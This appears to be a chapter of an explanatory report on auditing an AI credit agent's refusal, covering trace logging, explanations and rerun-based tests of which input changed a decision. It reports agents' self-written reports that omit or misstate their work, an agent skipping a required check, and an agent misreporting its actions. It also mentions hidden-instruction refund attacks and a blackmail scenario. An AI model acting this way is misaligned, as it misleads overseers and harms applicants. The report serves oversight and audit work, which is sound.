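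### Why a replay may end differently

An auditor with a full trace can read what happened without running anything. A replay, in which the agent does the task again, can test what would have happened under different conditions, but it may not reproduce the original result even with the same prompt.

Sampling is one reason a replay can differ from the original. If the model had a 70% chance of refusing at step 6 and a 30% chance of agreeing, a single replay would contradict the original refusal almost one time in three, and the difference would not be evidence about the effect of the note or the score. Developers can set the software to choose the most probable text every time, but tiny rounding differences in a busy data centre can still change a close choice. In an agent, one different choice can also change every later step. For example, a replayed agent might search the orders first, stop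 there and never open the note.

Outside data also changes between the two runs. Web pages disappear, the credit agency updates its score, and someone corrects a note in the applicant's file. The auditor can avoid this problem by giving the agent the stored results from the original run instead of live tools. This is also safer, since a live replay might email the applicant a second refusal. However, there will be no stored result if the agent requests something it didn't request in the original run.

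Even a complete trace doesn't let the retailer test a model that its supplier has withdrawn. Ojewale and colleagues point out that suppliers may also patch or retrain a model after a company has started using it. If the model's name stays the same, a log that contains only the name won't show the change. The retailer could protect itself by using a model whose weights it can download and store, or by negotiating access to old versions for as long as customers can complain. Otherwise it has to run any tests soon after the decision, before it knows which decisions customers will dispute.

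### Keeping enough without keeping everything

A complete trace of the €600 refusal includes the applicant's income, credit score and orders, a remark about an old argument, the sister's address and whatever the model inferred from these. Data protection law requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need for their purpose, and only for as long as they need it. Fuller traces are more useful to applicants who complain, but they also expose more personal data about everyone else.

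Nian and colleagues list some compromises, such as selective recording and redaction, but admit that they haven't shown which of them keep the record good enough for an audit. Redaction is the riskiest for the applicant, because software that blanks out free text before storing it would remove the note, which may be the only item that explains the refusal.

Ojewale and colleagues prefer to split the record between a shared log and a separate store that few people may open. The log holds identifiers, times, fingerprints and short redacted summaries, with pointers to the full text in the store. They want the system to log every access to the store, and they warn that organisations shouldn't use audit logs as a reason to watch their staff.

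Splitting the record also helps the retailer delete a note without breaking the hash chain. Erasing a note stored in the chain itself breaks every later link, but if the chain holds only the note's fingerprint, the chain can still be verified after the text is deleted. The fingerprint of a short entry can reveal its contents, however. There are perhaps a thousand possible credit scores, so anyone could compute the fingerprint of each and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the score before computing the fingerprint prevents this, provided the retailer deletes the number along with the score.

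How long to keep the full text is harder to decide. The data protection blog datenschutz notizen treats the AI Act's six months as a baseline for retention schedules. The draft standard that VDE summarises would reserve long-term storage for logs that a law or regulator requires. The retailer could sensibly restrict access to the full trace, delete it after the period promised on the application form, and suspend deletion as soon as a customer complains. This only helps if the refusal email tells applicants how long they have to complain. After deletion, the retailer could still prove which model and instructions it had used, but nobody could find out whether the note had affected the decision.

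## How can an organisation turn the record into an explanation?

Suppose the retailer kept a full trace of the run that ended in the €600 refusal. The trace contains the score, the note and the email, but also identifiers, timestamps and software messages. Few applicants could make sense of it, and the trace of a longer run can fill hundreds of pages.

The quickest alternative is to use what the agent has already written about its own work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 real sessions. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model given only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Summaries are partly meant to leave things out, but the reports were no fuller in sessions that later needed human correction. The further an agent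 departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. The researchers drew no conclusion about how often the reports were false, because the model they used to check statements was too lenient. Of 99 statements, it accepted 66 and a human reader accepted only 36.

The retailer's email has a similar gap. The agent consulted four sources, and the email mentions one.

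Another shortcut is to give the whole trace to a second language model and ask it to explain what happened. Vineis and colleagues tried this and found that a longer procedure, which ties every statement to a log entry, works much better.

### From log entries to a narrative

Agents log their work in different ways, so the procedure starts by using software to sort the trace's entries into six standard kinds: the user's request, tool inputs, tool outputs, the agent's written reflections, errors and the final response. It separates tool inputs from tool outputs because the agent wrote the inputs, while the outputs came from outside the agent.

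A language model then splits the goal into requirements small enough to check one at a time. Vineis and colleagues take these requirements from the user's request, but the retailer would have to take them from the credit manager's instructions. Suppose the instructions tell the agent to get a credit score, find out whether the customer paid for past orders on time, check the declared income against a payslip or bank statement, and email the customer a decision.

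For each requirement, the method records the answers to three questions at every step:

- Did the agent act as if the requirement was met?
- Do the agent's own notes or tool inputs support that?
- Do results from outside support it?

The answer to the first question comes from the agent's next action. If the agent then decides the request, it is treating the income check as settled. A language model proposes all three answers and must cite a trace entry for every "yes". An ordinary program then rejects any citation that points to a missing entry or the wrong kind of entry, such as the agent's own reasoning cited as an outside result. An optional further check tests whether the cited text supports the requirement. Without a valid citation, the answer stays "no".

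Three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways, each with a label. The agent's behaviour fits the evidence in four of these combinations and does not in the other four. One of the mismatches, "ungrounded", means that the agent acted as if a requirement was met although nothing in the trace supports this. The other three cover the opposite mistake, such as asking the applicant for an income figure that is already on the form.

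By the end of the run, the retailer's report might look like this:

| Requirement | Acted as if met? | Support in its own notes? | Support from outside? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a credit score | Yes | Yes: its reasoning cites the score | Yes: the agency's reply | Fully Grounded |
| Find out whether past orders were paid on time | Yes | No | Yes: the order history | Externally Grounded |
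| Check the declared income against a document | Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| Email the customer a decision | Yes | Yes: the text of the email | Yes: the mail server's confirmation | Fully Grounded |

The agent read the income on the application form, but it never opened a payslip or a bank statement, and neither appears in its reasoning. The label doesn't prove that the agent "thought" it had checked, because it may have treated the credit score as decisive and skipped the rest. Vineis and colleagues stress that a mismatch doesn't by itself show that a tool failed or that the agent's information was wrong, but the credit manager now knows which instruction to look into.

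One weakness of the labels is that the agent's own notes can count as support. If the agent had written "income verified" in its reasoning, the label could change to "Self Grounded", one of the four in which behaviour fits the evidence, even though nobody had seen a payslip. For any requirement that calls for outside evidence, the retailer should treat "Self Grounded" as a warning too.

Only now does a language model write the explanation. It receives the finished report instead of the raw trace, and may refer only to what is in it. For the instalment request, it might write:

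> The agent obtained a credit score of 560 (step 2) and searched the customer's past orders (step 3). It opened a staff note about a late fee (step 4). It then cited the score (step 5) and refused the request (step 6). No entry shows that it checked the declared income.

### How well the method works

Vineis and colleagues tested their method on 548 traces of agents answering questions from two standard test sets. GAIA questions call for tools such as web search and a calculator, and HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one source. The researchers compared their method with two shortcuts. In one, a language model filled in the whole structured report in a single pass, and the same narrator turned it into prose. In the other, a model explained the raw trace directly. All three versions used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so they differed only in procedure.

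The direct approach produced no explanation for 99 traces (18%), even after 20 attempts at each, while the full method produced one for every trace. Some traces exceeded the model's input limit on the plan the researchers used.

For 32 of the traces, a human annotator built the correct report by hand. On average, the method's reports matched it on 82% of the requirements, and the single-pass reports on 6%. The measure is strict, since one wrong detail makes the whole requirement count as wrong. The annotator also followed the method's own scheme, which probably helped the method. The match fell to 64% for a set of public traces that mostly contain the agent's reasoning and don't show its tool calls separately, which is consistent with less detailed logs producing worse explanations.

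Human raters approved of the overall quality of 97% of the full method's narratives and 31% of the direct explanations. Most of the direct explanations seemed reasonably complete, but the raters judged 46% plainly unfaithful to the trace. An AI judge that could compare the direct explanations with the method's own reports caught 10 of the 12 that the humans had rated unfaithful. But it was much more generous about overall quality, approving of 83% of the 23 direct explanations that both had rated, while the humans approved of 22%. A company that asked a language model only whether an explanation was good overall might therefore accept many that a careful reader would reject.

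All the test tasks were factual questions, so none of the traces involved a decision about a person. The raters could also compare the narrative with the trace or the report, which an applicant would not have.

### Starting from the conclusion

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool for reviewers who start with a conclusion and want to know what it is based on. The tool runs alongside an agent (Codex in the paper) and copies the messages, tool calls and results unchanged. A language model groups these records into pieces of evidence, and the pieces into phases such as inspecting, executing and validating. It then links them with labels such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". The reviewer can follow the links backwards from a claim and open the original record at any point.

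In one of their two examples, an agent added a path-finding function to NetworkX, an open-source library. Its final message reported one passing test run, but the graph showed two. The first tested the main behaviour and the second tested an error case, so the reviewer could see which test covered which part of the function.

For the €600 refusal, an auditor could start with the email's claim about a weak credit score and follow the "supports" link to the agency's reply, which gives a score of 560. That is above the minimum of 550 in the retailer's policy. A missing "checked by" link would show that nobody had confirmed that the agency's file belonged to the right person. But the "supports" links might never lead to the staff note, because the email doesn't mention it.

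The requirement-based method can also miss sources. If nobody wrote an instruction about staff notes, there is no requirement to label, and the note appears only as a step in the narrative. A thorough review would therefore check the agent's instructions and conclusions, then look through the sources that neither mentions.

Kim and colleagues warn that the groups and links in their graph may be incomplete, unstable or wrong because a language model generates them. They haven't yet tested whether reviewers find more errors with the tool than without it.

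### Six kinds of explanation

A faithful account of the steps doesn't tell the applicant whom to call or whether the retailer treats people fairly. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* covers these wider needs. The institute is the UK's national body for data science and AI. According to the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*, the guidance sets out good practice and isn't a statutory code. It is also under review because of the UK's 2025 data law, but its categories remain useful. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists six:

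- **Rationale:** the reasons for the decision, in plain language.
- **Responsibility:** who develops and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
- **Data:** what information the decision used, and where it came from.
- **Fairness:** what the organisation does to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably.
- **Safety and performance:** how accurate, reliable and secure the system is.
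- **Impact:** how the organisation has considered the effects on the person and on society.

Each kind of explanation can concern the process or the outcome. For data, the process side includes how the retailer vets the credit agency, and the outcome side includes this applicant's score of 560. The retailer can publish the process side in advance, but it can't provide most of the outcome side until the decision is made.

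Nobody needs all six types of explanation at once. The ICO has advised organisations to prioritise rationale and responsibility in most cases. An explanation of a refusal should also cover data, because applicants can't correct a mistake in information they don't know about.

### One refusal, two explanations

In this invented letter to the applicant, the first paragraph gives the rationale, the second the data, and the last the responsibility:

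> On 7 July, an AI agent refused your request to pay €600 in instalments. Its email gave your credit score as the reason, but your score was 560 and our minimum is 550, so the score did not require us to refuse. The agent read your application form, your credit score from [credit agency], your orders from the past two years, and a note that an employee wrote after talking with you about a late fee. You can read the note at [link]. We are testing whether it affected the decision and will send you the result by [date]. We made two mistakes. The agent did not check your income as our rules require, and no employee looked at the refusal before we sent it. [Name] in our credit team can decide your request again. Please send a payslip or bank statement, and tell us if anything above is wrong. You can reach [name] at [telephone number].

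Links below the letter could lead to the other three kinds. The auditor needs the same facts with the evidence for each, and needs to know where the evidence runs out:

| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The reason in the email does not fit the policy | Step 2: score of 560. Credit policy: minimum of 550. Step 7: email citing the score |
| No sign of the required income check | Step 1: declared income only. No payslip, statement or lookup in any step |
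| The agent read a staff note that its reasoning and email leave out | Steps 4, 5 and 7. The instructions neither allowed nor banned staff notes. Effect on the decision unknown; reruns due by [date] |
| No employee checked the refusal | The waiver of this check expired on 30 June; the agent sent the refusal on 7 July |
| The model changed after the approval | Approval on 3 March; new version live on 2 April; no record of a new test |
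| Responsibility | Credit manager: approval and instructions. Risk officer: waiver. No name on record for restoring the check |
| Limits of the record | Hash chain intact, and the last fingerprint matches the outside copy. The log omits blocked and repeated steps |

Neither version states that the note caused the refusal, because the trace can't show that without further tests. The two mistakes in the letter are the applicant's best grounds for a complaint, though a lawyer might advise the retailer to leave them out. Writing both versions from one report also makes them less likely to contradict each other, as Dun & Bradstreet's two assessments of CK apparently did.

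### Do explanations help the people who read them?

An explanation can be accurate and still fail to help anyone judge the decision. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in May in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each saw eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correctly judging which were right. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw a different kind of explanation.

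| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures don't quite support this for written reasoning, because people who saw it accepted more correct answers but no more wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, while arguments both for and against lowered it by about seven. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so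 both differences could be due to chance.

The participants' opinions were a poor guide to what helped them. They rated the one-sided arguments as helpful 83% of the time for understanding how the AI reached its answer, more than any other kind of explanation, even though a different model had written those arguments afterwards.

In April, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reported a test of counterfactuals, the form of explanation that the CJEU thought might be enough for a credit score. Counterfactuals that gave a range ("with a score between 580 and 620, we would have agreed") made people rely on the AI significantly more than no explanation did, but those that gave a single value did not. When the researchers hid key features of the case, the difference disappeared, and people in every group followed the AI most of the time. This is worrying because an applicant may trust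 the decision just as much when the letter leaves out the note.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm used a web agent that displayed its steps. One participant asked it to order a pizza, and the agent's log recorded three items added to the basket. The participant read the log and believed it, but the basket held only two. On a harder task, working out the savings from annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.

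The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a run with another twelve people. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This is encouraging for Vineis and colleagues' method, which is built around requirements. In a final study, again with twelve people, an interface based on these lessons helped participants find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The samples are small, but a credit officer who reads a tidy account of an agent's steps could easily make the same mistake.

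### Empty explanations

Researchers call explanations that contain no information but still satisfy people "placebic". In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to claim their state pension. After each practice question, a third of the participants got a useful explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another third got a placebic one, for example that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". The rest got no explanation.

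In the test that followed, people who had read useful explanations were off by 2.5 years on average. Those who had read empty ones were off by 3.1, about as much as those who had read none (2.9). Yet the two groups that read explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent. A satisfaction survey might therefore never reveal that an explanation is empty, as in "We refused your request because you did not meet our lending criteria."

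Empty explanations may also raise trust, but the evidence for this is less certain. Shymanski and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Eiband and others in which empty explanations raised people's trust in a recommendation system as much as real ones did. Another study found that empty explanations increased trust only if people believed the explanations came from a human. A study described in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) suggests that, where the effect occurs, people may be treating the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations from a language model also made people more confident in its answers, but no better at spotting the wrong ones.

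Citations don't remove the danger. According to the research review in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can increase trust even when the source only weakly supports the answer. A letter full of references to "step 2" and "step 5" could impress an applicant who has no way to look them up. The retailer should check that each entry supports the sentence that cites it, and give the applicant the underlying facts.

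Explanations seem to work better when they include the AI's weaknesses. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and others in which explanations did more to improve people's decisions about when to rely on an AI if the explanations showed where and why it might fail. The sentence about the unchecked income in the letter to the applicant does this.

### Understanding a decision and contesting it

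None of these experiments measured whether people could get a wrong decision about themselves reversed, and there is more argument than evidence on that question. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused her because of "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". She understands the reason but has nothing she can use to show that it is wrong. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study with experts on the GDPR, concludes that an explanation is probably inadequate for contesting a decision unless it makes clear how the model works and why it reached its result.

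*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* adds that advice on how to succeed next time starts from the wrong assumption, that the refusal was correct and the person needs to become creditworthy. People who contest a refusal maintain that they were already creditworthy and would have repaid the money. To argue this, the applicant for the €600 needs to know the score, the minimum and the missing income check, and needs someone who will look at a payslip. The original email provided none of these.

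### How much detail is too much?

Jang and Sundar (2026) argue in *Less Interaction But More Explanation* that long lists of steps may make people less willing to supervise an agent at all. ChatGPT's agent mode shows users what it is doing in real time, but they think there are too many steps to review. Their position paper includes no experiment, but participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues similarly complained that the agent's reasoning and screenshots were wordy and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing something.

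The usual advice is to arrange the detail in layers. The ICO's *Task 6* recommends putting the most relevant explanations first and the rest behind links or expanding sections. People who tested a web agent for *ReUseIt* (2025) asked for something similar. Jang and Sundar would also let users choose which explanations they see and when. They distinguish explanations of the steps taken, of what the agent is unsure about, and of how several agents worked together. The last kind matters because people may trust a result more when several agents agree on it, even if all the agents relied on the same source.

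Layers make an explanation easier to read, but readers can still miss what matters, because many will stop at the first layer and someone has to choose what goes there. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a step list detailed enough to reveal errors is too long to read, while a summary of the overall process can hide them. For example, a retailer could produce a clear first page ("We checked your application, your credit score and your past orders") and leave the staff note three clicks away.

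A better rule would be to put whatever a reader might dispute in the first layer. That would include every mismatch between the agent's behaviour and the evidence, and every source the agent read but didn't mention in its reasons. In the €600 case, these are the unchecked income and the note. Successful steps, such as the search of the order history, can go behind a link because an applicant is unlikely to dispute them. The ICO also advises organisations to treat an explanation as a conversation and let people discuss the decision with a competent human. An applicant could then ask why the note matters.

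## How can one test which information changed a decision?

The retailer can test whether the staff note affected the refusal, as promised in the letter to the applicant. It can have the agent decide the same request many times with the note and many times without it, then compare how often the agent refuses.

### Twenty runs with the note, twenty without

The retailer's developers use the trace to restore the run to the end of step 4, when the agent had read the note but not yet decided, and let it continue 20 times. Then they do the same with the note left out. A dummy email tool records each decision. Suppose they get these results:

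| Version of the file | Refused | Agreed | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the note | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Without the note | 5 | 15 | 25% |

The difference is 55 percentage points. Some of it could be luck, because the agent can answer the same prompt differently each time. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary if the developers repeated the whole experiment:

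standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 20) ≈ 0.13

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from about 29 to 81 points. It excludes zero, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is still uncertain. With 100 runs of each kind and the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 43 and 67 points.

This formula is crude for such small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against it and recommends methods that work better with little data. One alternative, which combines a Wilson interval for each rate, gives a range of about 24 to 73 points here, so the note still clearly matters.

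The test needs runs with the note as well as runs without it. The agent agreed in four of the runs with the note, so a single rerun that removed the note and ended in agreement would prove very little. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about models that reason in writing. In its experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small model, decided 100 times per prompt whether to interview a job candidate. On the eight prompts the researchers chose for closer study because the answers varied, it said yes 46% of the time on average, so a single run would have been little more informative than a coin toss.

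### Changing only the note

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should test this by having the same agent continue from the same restored state, with only the suspected item changed.

They also found that a restored state can be wrong without anyone noticing. In a simulated environment, they saved 24 states and restored five copies of each. The copies always behaved like one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. The differences never changed the final result, and the test involved no language model. Still, the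 retailer should compare its reruns with the original run as well as with each other. If the agent had agreed in all 20 runs with the note, the developers should have suspected their reconstruction.

To test whether the note changed the decision, the retailer must remove both the note and everything the agent wrote after reading it. Otherwise, the note could still influence the decision through the agent's later reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and then moved parts of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more reasoning they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, although the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

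A third set of runs could use a harmless note of similar length, such as "prefers to be contacted by email". If the agent also refused less often with that note, the developers would know that the difference came from the original note's wording rather than from a shorter prompt or an empty file.

### What the retailer can tell the applicant

The results would support a message like this:

> We ran your request again 40 times, 20 with the staff note in your file and 20 without it. The agent refused 16 times with the note and 5 times without it, so the note made a refusal much more likely. [Name] will now decide your request again without the note.

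A counterfactual like this might satisfy the CJEU, but the retailer can't promise that the agent would have agreed without the note, since it still refused a quarter of the time.

The applicant may want to know whether the note made the difference in July. If the note never makes the agent more lenient, about 5 of the 16 refusals would have happened without it, and the other 11, or 69%, depended on it. With so few runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 86%. If 100 runs of each kind gave the same rates, the range would narrow to about 56% to 78%, and the retailer could then fairly write that the note "probably" made the difference.

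### Scores for single predictions

The retailer already suspected that the note had changed the decision. When nobody knows which input to suspect, attribution methods can score every input for its influence on the decision. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, come from work on conventional models.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted formula that approximates the model near that case, and uses the weights as the explanation.

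SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. In principle, it adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. Suppose the agent refuses 10% of requests with a good score and no note, 25% with this applicant's score alone, 45% with the note alone, and 80% with both. The note adds 35 points if it comes first and 55 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 45 points. The score adds 15 or 35 points, so its value is 25. The two values add up to the full 70-point rise from 10% to 80%.

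Removing inputs to see how the decision changes works well when the list of inputs is fixed. During a long run, however, an agent chooses its own inputs. If the developers remove an applicant's credit score, the agent may query a second agency, which changes the list. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since 20 pieces of information can be present or absent in more than a million ways. And scoring each input's effect on the final refusal doesn't explain other choices in the run, such as why the agent never checked the applicant's income.

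Chaduvula and colleagues compared the two settings in *From Features to Actions*. Their rank correlation of 0.86 for a conventional model came from a simple program that sorts job advertisements into IT and other jobs. The correlation measures how similar the ranking of influential words remained when the researchers slightly changed the input. It was only 0.61 for a small neural network on the same task, so explanations were less stable for that model even though it was not an agent.

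The agent traces came from 50 airline customer service tasks and 33 web research tasks. GPT-5 read each trace without seeing the outcome and marked violations of six rules, such as choosing the right tool. In the airline tasks, runs in which the agent tracked the task's state inconsistently succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 74% for the other runs. In the web tasks, the agent chose a wrong tool in 48% of failed runs and in no successful run, but only two runs succeeded.

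The SHAP ranking couldn't explain individual failures, but its inputs were these marks, not the text an agent had read. The study therefore doesn't show how SHAP would perform on the retailer's prompt.

The trace-based diagnosis isn't a causal test either. Airline runs with a faulty tool call succeeded more often (70%) than runs without one (57%), but this doesn't show that faulty calls help. The researchers suggest that the agents that made faulty calls may have been attempting more complex operations. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give another example of how counts can mislead. In a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks came through data returned by outside services, but 84.6% of the tasks they analysed had the attack placed there, so the count isn't evidence that this route is especially vulnerable.

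### Ranking the steps of a run

A company could ask a language model to read the trace and name the step responsible for a failure, but *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best accuracy for this on the Who&When benchmark was about 14%.

Trajectory attribution instead ranks the earlier steps of a run by how much each contributed to a later action. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that also works when nothing has visibly failed. In one example, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent issues a refund. The method traces the refund to the agent's memory of high ratings for earlier refunds.

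The method shows the model the history of the run one step at a time. After each step, it measures the probability that the model would now take the action it eventually took. The step's score is the rise in the logarithm of that probability:

score of step *i* = log p(action | steps 1 to *i*) − log p(action | steps 1 to *i* − 1)

For the refusal, invented figures might look like this:

| Information revealed | Probability of refusal | Score |
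|---|---|---|
| Application form | 15% | (starting point) |
| Credit score | 30% | +0.69 |
| Order history | 25% | −0.18 |
| Staff note | 80% | +1.16 |

The note ranks first. The method then scores each sentence in the top-ranked steps by how much less likely the action becomes when that sentence is removed, and by how likely the action is when only that sentence is kept.

Qian and colleagues tested this on eight runs they constructed with the model Llama 3.1 70B. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have led to the action, and the researchers kept those that all five had marked. The method's top sentence was one of these sentences 94% of the time, compared with 81% for removing each sentence in turn. With so few runs, the gap may amount to only two passages. A larger problem is that the people judged what had probably influenced the model, so a method that agrees with them gives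 plausible explanations that may or may not be faithful.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) presents a much larger benchmark of 1,351 runs from three sources of agent tests. It names one earlier step in each run as the main cause of the agent's behaviour. A language model helped write these labels, and people reviewed them. The researchers tried two simple methods. One reveals the steps in order, as Qian and colleagues do, and the other removes each step in turn. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

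| Behaviour to explain | Runs scored | Revealing steps in order | Removing one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusing something unsafe | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9% | 53.7% |

Neither method is reliable enough to settle a complaint, and which one does better depends on the behaviour. Both do worse when the cause lies further back. Removing steps found the cause of 95% of refusals when it came immediately before the refusal, but only 45% when other steps lay between. For ordinary tasks, the rate fell from 100% to 12%. The other steps through which an attack took effect were also harder to find. Removing one step at a time ranked only 21% to 29% of them in its top three, depending on the source, in runs where earlier steps had prepared the attack.

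These labels are judgments too, since nobody reran the agents to confirm them. Both methods need the probabilities that the model assigns to its text, which a supplier may not disclose. The retailer could still use such a ranking to choose two or three possible causes from a long agent run, then test those with reruns.

### When either cause is enough

Removal probably does so badly on ordinary tasks because later steps often repeat the user's request, so the agent can manage without the original. Reruns have the same problem. Suppose the customer's file also contains an entry about a late payment. If either the note or the entry is enough to make the agent refuse, removing only one of them won't change the decision, and a careless tester would conclude that neither affected it.

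In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested four models on long documents that state the same fact more than once. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of correct answers stayed correct when the researchers covered only the passage that a benchmark listed as the source, but not when they covered every copy of the fact. Each model contributed only 25 to 32 answers, but the effect was large in all four.

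The remedy is to test the suspects together as well as separately. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) uses a similar check for models that receive two inputs, running the model on each input alone to distinguish cases where either was enough from cases where it needed both. Here are invented refusal rates for each situation:

| Left in the file | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
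| Note and late payment | 80% | 80% |
| Note only | 80% | 10% |
| Late payment only | 80% | 10% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% |

The note and the late payment each have a Shapley value of 35 points in both situations, but the situations are very different for the applicant. If both items are needed for the decision, getting either one corrected will probably reverse it, but if either is enough, the applicant has to get both corrected. The retailer should therefore report the four rates as well as the scores.

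A model may also have learned the same information in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared attribution scores before and after training models on some of the passages in question. For Llama 3 8B, the two rankings agreed only weakly, at 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical. If the retailer deleted its rule about low credit scores from the instructions, the agent might still refuse people with low credit scores because of what it learned about lending in training, so a low attribution score for the rule would not show that it was irrelevant.

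### Edits that no longer fit

An edit can create a case that would never occur. If the developers raise the credit score to 800 but leave unpaid bills in the order history, the agent may refuse because the file looks suspicious. If they replace the note with "removed for testing", the agent may react to those words.

Macar and colleagues found that artificial edits can also hide an effect. They used a scenario in which some models resort to blackmail, and inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the models' reasoning. Sentences that the researchers had written or taken from another context changed the outcome little, while sentences that the model had generated at that point in its reasoning had a much larger effect and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. If an artificial edit barely changes a decision, that is therefore poor evidence that the information doesn't matter.

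An agent's edited history can also contradict the state of the world. Suppose an agent cancels an order by mistake. If a tester deletes the mistake from the history but leaves the order cancelled, the agent faces a situation that could not have arisen. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that to measure the full effect, a tester must either go back to before the mistake or change the history and the world together.

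### Early steps change everything after them

Restarting a run too early can also make the wrong step look responsible for a mistake. In Shah's example, a support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. If a tester restarts the run at the lookup, the agent also makes the refund decision again, and some of the new runs will end without a refund. The lookup then appears to matter although it had nothing to do with the mistake.

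Shah's solution is to restart from each step and find the last one at which a fresh start still changes the outcome. In this example, that step is the decision to refund, because the refund follows almost automatically from it. Shah tested the method on two artificial cases with known causes. In one, it found the decisive step. In the other, two steps had to go wrong together, and Shapley values divided the responsibility almost equally between them (0.44 and 0.45). Nobody has yet shown that the method works as well on real agents.

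*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step with several corrected versions and reruns everything after it. It counts the step as responsible if any version turns the failure into a success. By itself, this test can blame the wrong step, because a rerun can succeed by chance. If each rerun has a one-in-five chance of succeeding whatever the correction, at least one of three will succeed about 49% of the time.

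### Cost and retired models

The 50 airline runs in *From Features to Actions* cost $11.36 and the 33 web runs $14.15, or about 23 and 43 cents each. At those prices, the retailer's 40 runs would cost between $9 and $17, which is reasonable for a disputed refusal of €600 but not for every refusal. Testing every combination of ten pieces of information 20 times each would take 20,480 runs and cost roughly $4,700 to $8,800. Shah's method tests only a sample of the combinations, which saves money but makes the result less precise.

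Testing more items produces more false alarms. If the retailer tests 20 irrelevant items and uses a 95% interval for each, about one of them will seem to matter by chance. The retailer should repeat the test on any item that seems to matter before telling the applicant that it affected the decision.

If the supplier has withdrawn the model, the retailer can only test a successor, and the results would show how the successor treats the note. Even a model that is still available may give different answers to identical requests. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a hosted model, and none of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched. A model they ran themselves reproduced its answers in all 34 calls.

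### Reasons that give the same result

Suppose the retailer runs the test correctly and finds that the note clearly matters. The developers can then split the note and test each part separately. If the agent refuses 6 times in 20 with only "argued about a late fee" and 15 times in 20 with only "be careful", the warning seems to matter more than the mention of the argument.

But the agent may have taken "be careful" as an instruction from staff to refuse, as a hint of fraud, or as a sign that the customer was difficult. Each reading could produce these numbers. The developers could rule some readings out by testing more wordings, but they would still be inferring the model's reasoning from its decisions. Yuan and colleagues describe a similar limit for repeated facts. Covering one copy or all of them can show whether an answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used.

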